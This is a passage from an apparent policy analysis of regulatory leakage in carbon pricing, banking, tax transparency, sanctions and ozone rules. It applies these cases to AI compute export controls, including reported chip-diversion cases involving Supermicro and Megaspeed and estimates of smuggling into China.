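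The US rule reduced lead in the air near the affected plants by about 44%, and only 10 of the 15 battery-recycling plants open in 2007 were still operating at the end of 2014. US exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014, after several flat years. Value added at Mexican battery recyclers grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62% in the five years before. Value added in similar Mexican industries shrank by 2%.

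The researchers also measured harm at the destination, which few studies in this literature do. They compared babies born to mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies born to mothers living two to four miles away. The share with a low birthweight rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from about 9.5%. Among births at hospitals that mainly serve poorer families, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%.

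Tanaka and colleagues could not calculate a leakage rate, partly because US output figures are confidential when there are so few plants, and partly because Mexico did not systematically measure airborne lead outside its capital. The timing is still strong evidence of leakage, since exports departed from their earlier trend within months of the new limit.

They also caution that battery recycling may be unusual. Cleaning up a plant is expensive, so the rule gave firms a strong reason to leave. Used batteries and refined lead are fairly easy to transport, so firms could leave without losing suppliers or customers. Industries with high clean-up costs are usually harder to move. International law also limited where the batteries could go. The United States has not ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which bars most other countries from trading such waste with it, and it had separate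 agreements only with Canada and Mexico.

### Why forecasts and measurements differ

Free allowances explain part of the gap. Most studies of goods trade cover the first three phases of the EU scheme, up to 2020, when governments gave vulnerable industries many of their allowances free. A firm that closed a plant would generally lose its free allowances, which gave it a reason to keep the plant open. These studies therefore measured leakage under a policy that included strong protection against it.

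Carbon prices were also low. The EU price averaged about €10 a tonne in the data that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used, which is small compared with the cost of moving a factory. But low prices can't be the full explanation, because the Chinese pilot schemes shifted investment within three years of starting, at an average price of about $5 a tonne.

The difference between old and new plants helps explain that result. The owner of an existing steelworks has already paid for it, so will keep it running as long as sales cover operating costs. A company choosing a site for a new plant compares the full cost in each place and can change its mind at little expense. A rule can therefore redirect investment quickly while the output of existing plants barely changes. Most of the effect on production appears years later, as old plants close and firms don't replace them.

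Ex-post studies usually compare regulated firms or regions with unregulated ones, so they miss effects common to both. If European demand for coal falls, for instance, the world price drops and other countries burn more. Whole-economy models can include that effect, but many assume that capital stays in its own country, which rules out the investment leakage that ex-post studies find most clearly. The models also rely on past estimates of how strongly trade responds to price. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Justin Caron's argument that these estimates lower the modelled leakage rates.

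The low measured rates are therefore good evidence about mild rules with generous exemptions, but weak evidence about a strict rule in an industry that is building most of its capacity now.

### Electricity and resource shuffling

Forecasts and measurements agree best for electricity. Chen and colleagues report a modelled leakage rate of 45% for California's carbon market, and a rate of 42% from a model by Daubanes, Henriet and Schubert. Daubanes and colleagues warn that the total could pass 100% once higher US coal exports and extra gas production are counted. Fowlie's simulation of California, described earlier, gave 62–65%. Electricity leaks easily because buyers can't tell one unit from another and the grid delivers it at once. Power plants outside the rule can also run for more hours without new construction.

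California tries to deal with this by making importers hold allowances for the carbon emitted in generating the electricity they bring in. That creates a new problem, which regulators call resource shuffling. Suppose a supplier in a neighbouring state owns a hydroelectric dam and a coal plant of the same size. Before the rule, it sells the coal power to California and the hydro power locally. Afterwards it swaps the contracts. Both plants run exactly as before, but California's recorded emissions from these imports fall to zero.

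If the coal plant emits 1 million tonnes a year, reported emissions fall by 1 million tonnes, emissions from power sold elsewhere rise by the same amount, and leakage is 100%. Because no production moves, resource shuffling is faster and cheaper than ordinary leakage, which requires running another plant harder.

California's rules forbid resource shuffling, but the ban is hard to enforce. A supplier may have good reasons to sign a new contract with a dam, and the paperwork for a genuine switch looks much the same as the paperwork for shuffling. To tell them apart, a regulator has to know what the supplier would have sold to California without the rule, which is the same baseline problem.

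### What border adjustments achieve

A border adjustment charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, so that foreign producers face the same cost as domestic ones. In the models, it reduces leakage but does not end it. Branger and Quirion found that it lowers the leakage rate by 6 percentage points if everything else stays the same, and Chen and colleagues found a reduction of about 8 points. The reduction is somewhat less than half of the mean leakage rate in Branger and Quirion's review, and less than a third of the mean in Chen and colleagues' review.

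Part of the leakage remains because the charge applies only to certain goods entering one market. It does not prevent leakage through fuel prices, and it does not help domestic firms that export to countries with no carbon price.

The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), covers aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Since January 2026 they have also owed a payment linked to the price of EU allowances. The first payments are due on 30 September 2027, according to the International Carbon Action Partnership. Free allowances for European producers of these goods will shrink gradually until 2034, so CBAM and free allowances will overlap for several years.

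The first evidence on prices comes from Indian steel. The European Commission's report *On the Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) cites an analysis by Vriz, Cojoianu, Fischer and Taschini of Indian steel exporters to the EU during the mechanism's reporting period. Firms with emissions near or below the EU average kept their sales volumes steady and raised prices by 2–3%, while prices at high-emission firms fell by about 9%.

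The Commission presents this as a sign that the charge rewards cleaner production, and it may well do so. But the same pattern would appear if Indian firms simply sent their cleanest steel to Europe and sold the rest elsewhere, just as the electricity supplier swapped its contracts. Telling these explanations apart would take figures on each firm's total output and emissions, not just its exports to the EU. The Commission has until 2028 to publish a formal assessment of CBAM's effect on leakage.

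*The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) models a version of CBAM that covers every sector in the EU scheme. It forecasts that the charge would cut the emissions in direct imports by 8.84%, but by only 5.19% when emissions further up the supply chain are counted. In the model, European buyers switch to goods that the charge does not target, and some of those goods are made with carbon-intensive materials.

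The Commission has found similar gaps in the real scheme. CBAM treats all scrap metal as having no emissions, even pre-consumer scrap, which is a by-product of new metal. It also covers steel but not most products made of steel, so a manufacturer can avoid the charge by making the finished product abroad. The Commission has proposed covering pre-consumer scrap and more steel and aluminium products from 2028, according to IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track* (2026).

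Two practical results are useful for other rules. An exemption for importers of less than 50 tonnes a year removes about 90% of importers from the scheme but keeps 99% of the emissions covered. Large importers also obtained data from foreign suppliers once they had to. After the Commission stopped accepting default values, the share of consignments above 1,000 tonnes with actual emissions figures rose from 25–31% to over 90%.

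Electricity is the exception, because importers normally have to use a default based on fossil-fuel generation, however clean their supplier is. Shuffling contracts therefore doesn't reduce the charge, but neither does building wind or solar farms abroad. After complaints, the Commission is considering easier conditions for proving that imported power is clean. Easing them would make the charge fairer to clean producers but also easier to avoid by shuffling.

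### How far the evidence applies to compute

Rented compute resembles electricity. An hour on an H100 is much the same in one country as in another, and the customer gets it over a network. Compute may travel even more easily than electricity, because power lines have limited capacity, while a training run takes place inside one cluster and only data, instructions and the finished weights need to cross a border.

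Cloud companies can also shuffle compute by changing which data centre serves which customers. Suppose a company has two data centres, and a denial rule covers only one of them. Denied customers rent 30,000 H100e in the covered data centre. The company moves their work to the other data centre and moves the same amount of other customers' work into the covered one. The covered data centre now supplies nothing to denied customers, but they still have their 30,000 H100e. Leakage is 100%, although nobody has bought or moved a chip. A regulator that checks only the covered data centre would conclude that the rule had fully worked.

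New data centres also resemble the new investment that moved quickly in the carbon studies. The owner of a planned data centre can still choose its location, and planned capacity is a large part of the total in a fast-growing industry. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year, half of it would always be less than a year old. Steelworks last for decades, so heavy industry's slow response to carbon prices is weak evidence of where AI companies will build next.

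The chip controls are also much stricter than a carbon price. At €10 a tonne, a European manufacturer could stay where it was and pay, but a Chinese developer who can't get a licence has to use another channel or go without. The lead rule is closer to the chip controls, since it imposed a demanding limit on an industry that could move its materials easily.

For a rule that covers chip sales but not rental, the modelled leakage rates of 42–65% for electricity are therefore a more reasonable starting point than the 3% median for manufactured goods. Carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but the effect of a denial rule depends on who uses the compute. Leakage could so be well above the electricity rates if denied developers outbid other customers for existing capacity, as in the previous section.

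The main reason to expect less leakage from compute rules than from carbon rules is the small number of chip suppliers. The owner of a gas plant in Nevada can burn more gas without California's permission, but the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can't add H100s unless Nvidia or a reseller supplies them. The US government can regulate Nvidia, which lets it limit new uncovered capacity at its source, as no carbon regulator can. This advantage applies only to future sales, because the owner of a foreign data centre can rent chips that are already running to new customers about as easily as a power plant can sell to a new buyer.

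## Leakage measured in bank regulation, tax, sanctions and ozone rules

Four other regimes resemble compute rules in ways that carbon prices do not. Bank regulators have set rules for only some of the lenders in a market. Tax authorities try to track money that owners can move abroad about as easily as a developer can rent a distant chip. The export controls on Russia leave other countries free to buy the same goods. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, penalised countries that did not join.

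### Bank capital rules that missed foreign branches

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money and absorbs losses when borrowers default. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to loans and other assets, weighted by risk. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a bank that faces a higher minimum may lend less rather than raise more capital. Regulators can therefore restrain lending in a boom by raising the minimum, provided that other lenders don't make the loans instead.

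In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) tested for leakage among UK banks between 1998 and 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, gave each bank it regulated its own minimum capital ratio, between 8% and 23%. Its rules covered 104 banks in the sample (48 UK-owned banks and 56 subsidiaries of foreign banks) but not the 173 UK branches of foreign banks. A subsidiary is a separate company, while a branch is part of the foreign bank and answers to its home regulator, which typically required 8%. Two foreign banks lending to the same British firm could therefore face different rules if one used a subsidiary and the other a branch.

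The FSA changed individual banks' minimum capital ratios 132 times, basing its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, not on how fast it was lending. Changes in a bank's bad loans barely predicted changes in its minimum. So when a bank's lending fell after its minimum rose, the rise was probably the cause. When the FSA raised a bank's minimum by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, the bank's lending fell by about 7%.

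The researchers matched each branch with the covered banks that lent to the same industries, then estimated how the branch's lending responded to the changes in those banks' lending that the FSA's decisions caused. Each one-point cut in the covered banks' lending growth raised the branches' lending growth by about three points.

That is not a leakage rate of 300%, because the branches were much smaller. The average branch lent £0.63 billion a quarter and the average covered bank £9.5 billion. Allowing for size and for the number of banks on each side gives

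L = 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 33%

Aiyar and colleagues report leakage of 32.9%. Their six versions of the estimate range from 2.7 to 3.3 points, which would put leakage between 30% and 36%. They regard the result as a lower bound because firms could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds. They expect those routes to matter less, since most lending depends on local knowledge of the borrower.

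The same figures imply that the branches supplied only about a tenth of the lending in the sample, yet they offset a third of the cut. A regulator who judged the gap by the branches' share of lending would have greatly underestimated its importance.

The covered banks did not pick up one another's lost customers. Aiyar and colleagues attribute this to the branches' advantage, since covered banks faced an average minimum capital requirement of about 11%, against 8% for the branches. Their preliminary work suggests that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this shift was larger than the shift between unrelated banks. A cloud company with both covered and uncovered data centres is in a similar position.

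One objection is that the FSA mostly acted on individual banks. If every covered bank faced the same increase, none would lose business to a covered rival, and each might cut its lending by less. This objection is limited here because the FSA's changes tended to coincide. The one-third figure is still specific to its time and place because it depends on the size of the foreign branches, which was growing.

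Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, introduced a remedy. It lets national regulators raise an extra capital requirement in a boom, and under its reciprocity principle, foreign regulators apply the increase to their own banks' lending in that country. The requirement then depends on where the borrower is, whatever the lender's legal form. Aiyar and colleagues expected this to close the branch gap, but they could not test that because their data end before the requirement began.

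### Tax treaties with only some havens

A person who keeps money abroad usually owes tax at home on the income it earns. The home tax authority can collect that tax only if it knows about the account, and banks in tax havens used to keep their accounts secret. In April 2009 the G20 countries told each haven to sign at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information or face sanctions. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

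The threshold left many pairs of countries without a treaty. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, counted 52 havens and about 220 possible partners, so a full network would have needed around 11,000 treaties. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing for the countries losing tax. The duty was also weak, because a tax authority had to ask about a named person it already had grounds to suspect. The United States made only 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

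The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks, gave the researchers quarterly figures on deposits in 13 havens, by the depositor's country, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. The researchers measured how deposits changed after pairs such as France and Switzerland signed a treaty, and compared this with the change in pairs that had not signed one.

A treaty lowered deposits by about 11%. Companies, which the treaties hardly affected, owned perhaps half of the money, so the fall among tax evaders was probably nearer 22%. Treaties typically took three to five quarters to enter into force. Most of the response came two or more quarters after signature, so measurements from the first few months would have missed most of it.

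The money mainly went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, and had no effect on their deposits in havens that did. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%.

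Johannesen and Zucman do not calculate a leakage rate, but their estimates imply one. Suppose French residents have $100 million in havens, including $10 million in a haven that now signs a treaty with France. When their analysis weights each treaty by the deposits it covers, the signing haven loses about 14% of its French deposits, or $1.4 million. The $90 million in other havens rises by about 1.2%, or $1.1 million, so leakage is roughly 80%.

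This figure is rough because the estimated shift is only just statistically significant at the weaker conventional level, and it can't be detected once the analysis controls for every yearly change in each country and each haven. The treaty effect is more reliable because it survives those controls. Treaties also had no effect on deposits between banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion but would probably have fallen too if the havens that signed had suffered an unrelated slump. A study of compute could similarly check whether a rule seems to affect customers it has no reason to affect.

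If a French saver holds a Swiss account through a Panamanian shell company, the deposit statistics count the money as Panamanian. Almost a quarter of haven deposits belonged on paper to other havens. A Swiss treaty with a country like France reduced these deposits too. If French residents owned a tenth of them, the treaty would have cut their holdings through shell companies by about 45%, several times the effect on accounts in their own names. Trade statistics that record where a chip's first buyer is located likewise don't show who ends up with the chip.

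The regulated quantity also matters, as it did for carbon. The treaties were meant to collect tax, so a depositor could comply by declaring the money and leaving it in Switzerland. The only direct evidence on declaring comes from Switzerland, where European account holders declared 10–20% of their interest income. That share grew no faster in countries with a treaty than in countries without one.

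Johannesen and Zucman concluded that the G20 should press havens to sign treaties with all countries through one comprehensive agreement. The threshold of 12 treaties had given each haven a reason to stop there, because the havens with the fewest treaties attracted the deposits that others lost. For the same reason, the number of countries that sign up to a compute rule would be a poor measure of its coverage. A better measure would weight each country by the compute its data centres could rent out.

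### Near-complete reporting

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published such an agreement in 2014. Under its Common Reporting Standard (CRS), banks and other financial institutions identify their foreign account holders and report balances and income to their own tax authority every year. The authority sends the information to the account holder's home country without waiting for a request. The first institutions began collecting data in 2016, and the first exchanges took place in September 2017. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory research group, reports that 125 tax administrations took part in 2025.

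The United States did not join and exchanges information only through separate agreements with partner countries. Its own law, in force since 2014, requires foreign institutions to report on American clients.

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, tracked the deposits of EU and OECD residents from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. After a haven passed its law adopting the standard, these residents' deposits there fell by 11.9% relative to their deposits in non-havens, or about $46 billion in total. When they left out EU member states, which had already been exchanging some information, the fall was 27.9%. After the standard took effect in most countries, deposits in the United States rose by 10.9% relative to other non-havens, or about $60 billion. The 2020 journal version has slightly smaller estimates of about $45 billion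 for the fall in havens and $55 billion for the US rise.

The $55 billion and $45 billion estimates can't be combined into a leakage rate (the ratio would be 122%) because they compare different groups of countries around different dates, and some of the money arriving in the United States may have come from places other than havens. The study also does not measure how much money returned to its owners' home countries. It does show that a single large country outside a nearly complete system can attract substantial sums within about a year.

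An OECD study, *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, covers a longer period and more places. Automatic exchange of information was associated with a 22% fall in deposits from outside these centres, whereas exchange on request was associated with a fall of around 10% in its early years. Foreign-owned deposits in the centres fell by 24%, or $410 billion, between 2008 and 2019.

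The best evidence on compliance comes from Denmark. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, matched 300,000 reports on foreign accounts with the tax records of about 5 million adults. They looked for three responses:

- Some people brought money home. Transfers from their own haven accounts began to rise in 2013, when the G20 adopted automatic exchange as its goal, while other transfers from havens did not rise in the same way. Each krone brought home added about a krone to the wealth on the owner's tax return, which suggests that the accounts had been hidden.
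- Others left the money abroad and declared it. The number of taxpayers reporting foreign financial income roughly tripled around 2016–2017, but most of them had little such income.
- The tax authority could catch more of the rest. The researchers and the authority audited 500 randomly chosen taxpayers whose banks had reported clearly more foreign income than they had declared.

Together these responses closed about two-thirds of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax lost on undeclared income abroad. The full paper, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (2024), puts the share at about 70%. The money that people brought home contributed most. The remaining 30% is not a leakage rate, because much of it may belong to people who did not respond to the standard. Boas and colleagues caution that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may gain less than Denmark.

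This improvement may not be due to wider membership alone, because the duty on banks changed at the same time. Automatic reports on every account replaced answers to occasional requests, and the OECD comparison suggests that this change had a large effect of its own. The growth of American deposits is clearer evidence about the effect of membership, because the new duty did not apply in the United States.

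### What the reporting standard still misses

Parrinello cites a preliminary estimate that havens report about 40% less wealth than they actually hold. The total held offshore has not fallen, although tax authorities can now see more of it. The gaps fall into two groups, both with close equivalents in compute rules.

One group is assets the standard leaves out, chiefly property and crypto-assets. *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025) uses records of UK property purchases by foreign companies to show that offshore investors replaced financial assets with property. It compares havens whose companies mostly had owners from countries that adopted the standard early with havens that were less exposed. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money leaving havens between 2013 and 2016, or about $45 billion, went into UK property.

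The size of this shift is uncertain. An earlier version of the work, *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, gave a much lower UK figure of £16–19 billion. It also estimated that 24–27% of the financial wealth leaving havens worldwide had ended up in property, but it extrapolated this from one country's market, so the global figure deserves less weight than the UK estimates.

The UK later narrowed this gap. A law announced in 2022 required offshore companies that own British property to name their ultimate owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad?*, by Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, found that purchases by companies registered in havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. Governments are also extending automatic exchange of information. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to including crypto-assets and 50 to including property, with the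 first exchanges due in 2028.

The other gaps affect accounts that the standard nominally covers. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3% of reported accounts but 48% of the wealth in them. Tax authorities can match 82–96% of directly held personal accounts to a taxpayer. In Denmark and Great Britain, they could match only about 60% of passive companies, which mainly hold investments, to their owners. Companies that count as active businesses do not have to name their owners, and the account holder initially declares whether it is active or passive.

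The duty to report can also pass to someone with little interest in doing it well. Bomare and Collin, whose work Parrinello summarises, examined leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there. The duty had passed to funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of which the clients controlled. Parrinello recommends returning the duty to the banks, which have reputations to protect and already collect much of the information. A similar question arises when a cloud provider sells capacity through a reseller and relies on the reseller to identify the customer.

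Enforcement in the havens also made a large difference. A study by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage, cited by Parrinello, found that strong enforcement increased repatriation by up to 73%. In havens that enforced the standard weakly, depositors did not respond to it. A country can therefore formally join the standard and still be outside it in practice.

### Export controls on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other countries barred exports of advanced electronics and many other goods to Russia. China, Turkey and Russia's neighbours in Central Asia did not join them. The coalition's rules covered direct sales and, on paper, many re-exports, but traders in third countries were much harder to supervise than exporters at home.

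Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, found that as direct Western exports to Russia collapsed, Western exports to the Caucasus and Central Asia rose, and they rose more for goods under sanctions. Many Russians and Russian businesses moved to the region in 2022, which would have raised its imports anyway. The larger increase in sanctioned goods is therefore much better evidence of rerouting than the increase in total trade.

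Only the extra exports to Russia's neighbours that went on to Russia count as leakage. A full calculation would also include goods that reached Russia through other places, such as Turkey, Hong Kong and mainland China. Chinese products that replaced Western ones would count too, but, like Chinese-made AI chips, only to the extent that the controls increased their sales.

The coalition responded with a common list of high-priority goods, mostly electronics, for exporters and customs officers to watch most closely. The EU also added companies in third countries to its sanctions lists and required exporters of certain goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts. A list of goods still works when trade moves to a new country, but a list of companies needs constant updating as new intermediaries appear.

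### The ozone treaty's penalty for staying outside

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. The protocol left two gaps. Countries could decline to join, and developing countries that did join could keep producing CFCs until 2010, while rich countries had to end most production in 1996.

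To discourage countries from staying out, the treaty banned its members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later extended the ban to products containing them. A country outside the treaty would lose its foreign supplies and some of its export markets. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade ban probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of affordable substitutes and a fund that paid developing countries to switch. Nobody can observe how much production would have moved to non-members without the ban.

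In the 1990s smugglers exploited the differences between members' rules by bringing CFCs into the United States and Europe from countries that could still make them. Recycled CFCs remained legal, and customs officers struggled to tell them from new ones. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for imports and exports, which gave officials on both sides of a border records to compare.

Universal membership did not end circumvention either. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) used atmospheric measurements to show that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the emissions because the gas spreads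 through the air, where anyone can measure it without the producer's cooperation. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, but they can't identify its customers.

### Comparing the regimes

The percentages in the table can't be ranked against one another because they measure different things. The bank figure concerns loans, the tax figures concern deposits or unpaid tax, the Russian evidence concerns trade, and the ozone evidence concerns emissions.

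| Regime | Gap | Measured leakage | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank capital rules, 1998–2007 | UK branches of foreign banks | 32.9% of the cut in covered lending | Foreign regulators apply the same requirement to their banks; effect forecast, not measured |
| Tax treaties with havens, 2009–2011 | Havens without a treaty | Roughly 80% of displaced deposits, implied by the estimates; total deposits unchanged | Automatic reporting in more than 100 countries; about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap closed |
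| Common Reporting Standard, since 2016 | The United States, property, crypto-assets, weak enforcement | No rate; about $55 billion more in US deposits and $45 billion in UK property | Public register of property owners in the UK; reporting on property and crypto-assets due from 2028 |
| Export controls on Russia, since 2022 | Traders in third countries | No rate; exports to neighbours rose more for sanctioned goods | Common list of priority goods, listing of intermediaries, bans on re-export in contracts |
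| Montreal Protocol, since 1987 | Non-members; later deadlines for developing countries | No rate; smuggling in the 1990s and unreported emissions after 2012 | Trade ban with non-members, trade licences, independent measurement |

When rules covered only some countries, the activity repeatedly moved to countries they left out. Deposits moved from havens that signed treaties to havens that did not, and Western goods were rerouted through Russia's neighbours. Near-complete membership had a deeper effect in Denmark, where people brought money home, though this was partly because of the stronger duty on banks. The remaining gap can still matter a great deal when it is a country as large as the United States.

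The amount of leakage depends on the regime. British firms that lost a bank loan mostly needed a lender who knew the local market, which helped limit leakage to about a third. Depositors can use a bank almost anywhere, and rented compute is closer to deposits than to loans in this respect. But the supply of chips limits how much compute can be rented, while banks in a tax haven can accept almost any amount of new money.

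The ozone treaty's approach of penalising trade with non-members applies only partly to AI compute rules. The treaty aimed to include every country, but the target of a denial rule will never join. For the chip controls, the members that matter are the countries where suppliers, resellers and data centres operate. An oversight rule has no such target, so trade penalties could in principle draw in every country, as long as members control something the others need.

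## Chips bought through resellers, subsidiaries and shell companies

Most AI chips change hands several times before anyone uses them. Nvidia mainly supplies companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus, which build its chips into servers. A distributor may buy the servers and sell them to a small cloud company, which has customers of its own. A buyer whom the first seller would refuse can buy indirectly at any later point in this chain.

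Each company knows its own customer fairly well and later buyers much less well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chip is sold four times and each seller has a 90% chance of learning the buyer's true plans. A chip maker relying on what the other sellers tell it would then have accurate information about roughly 66% of its chips (0.9⁴). This matters under US export law because a seller's liability for what later buyers do depends largely on what the seller knew or had reason to know.

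Ownership records normally reveal a subsidiary, and the ultimate-parent test covers it. A reseller has many legitimate customers, so only its sales records would show a diversion. A shell company does little business itself, and its registered owner may not be the person who controls it, so its paperwork can be complete but misleading.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme began around 2024 and that the defendants used a company in Southeast Asia to hide the Chinese customers (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

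One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

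Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, the $2.5 billion in the indictment is the value of the servers that Supermicro sold to the Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors quantify only $510 million of servers that went on to China, in April and May 2025, though they also allege that most of the company's orders ended up there. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, $510 million is about 29,000 H100e.

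### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in 2023. Its total assets grew roughly 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

The suspicion comes mainly from a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia's inspectors had found servers holding about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's table of known cases includes the difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e. The missing chips could be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at a site that the inspectors did not visit. Megaspeed says there is no evidence of illicit transfers.

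Megaspeed also shows that ownership records can fail to identify who controls a company. By November 2023 its shares belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, and Alice Huang, the previous owner, was no longer listed as a director. But Singapore's government says she was Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its key controllers when the government's inquiry began in 2025. An ultimate-parent test that relied on the share register would have treated the company as Singaporean.

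The US inquiry began in 2024. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that investigators had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its Megaspeed sales records, that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June, and that the Justice Department was now leading a criminal investigation. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). No charges against Megaspeed were public at the start of December (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

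Singapore's own inquiry has limits that matter for any rule that relies on transit countries. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police can pursue only offences under Singapore law, such as lying to a supplier about a server's destination. The police were trying to find out whether servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, but they could not establish this from Singaporean records alone. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Supermicro gave the police limited cooperation, and repeated requests to the US authorities for help with the company produced little.

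In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, issued a warning and barred her from the country. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

Export controls on AI chips can be evaded when the buyer on record is not the end user. In October 2023, the United States extended its licence requirements to overseas companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent, which restricted purchases through foreign subsidiaries. Resellers and shell companies can still hide who will use the chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about the end users. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority",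 a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. Nvidia said that input from senior US officials had made the board confident there was no national security risk. The board's independent investigation continues, and the company has set up a committee on export controls and is recruiting a chief compliance officer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the Securities and Exchange Commission is also examining whether Nvidia misled investors. The resignation and reinstatement have made Nvidia's checks on its customers a matter for its board, but they are not evidence of where Megaspeed's chips went.

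### Estimating smuggling from the export side

Epoch AI estimated how much compute smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025, excluding compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of chips on sale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

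The export-side estimate starts with 12 alleged cases from court documents and investigative journalism, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. The next largest case involves about 10,000 H100e, and the smallest involves six chips. Only a small part of the total rests on admissions, such as the Hao Global plea deal, which covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

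Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range gives a simplified version of the calculation:

- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 is about 106,000 H100e.
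- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 is about 55,000 H100e.
- The other ten cases add about 30,000 H100e.
- Together these make 191,000 H100e, and 80% of that is about 153,000.

The last step is to allow for undiscovered smuggling. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the total, the true figure is 153,000/0.25, or about 610,000 H100e. Epoch AI instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. Its median was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

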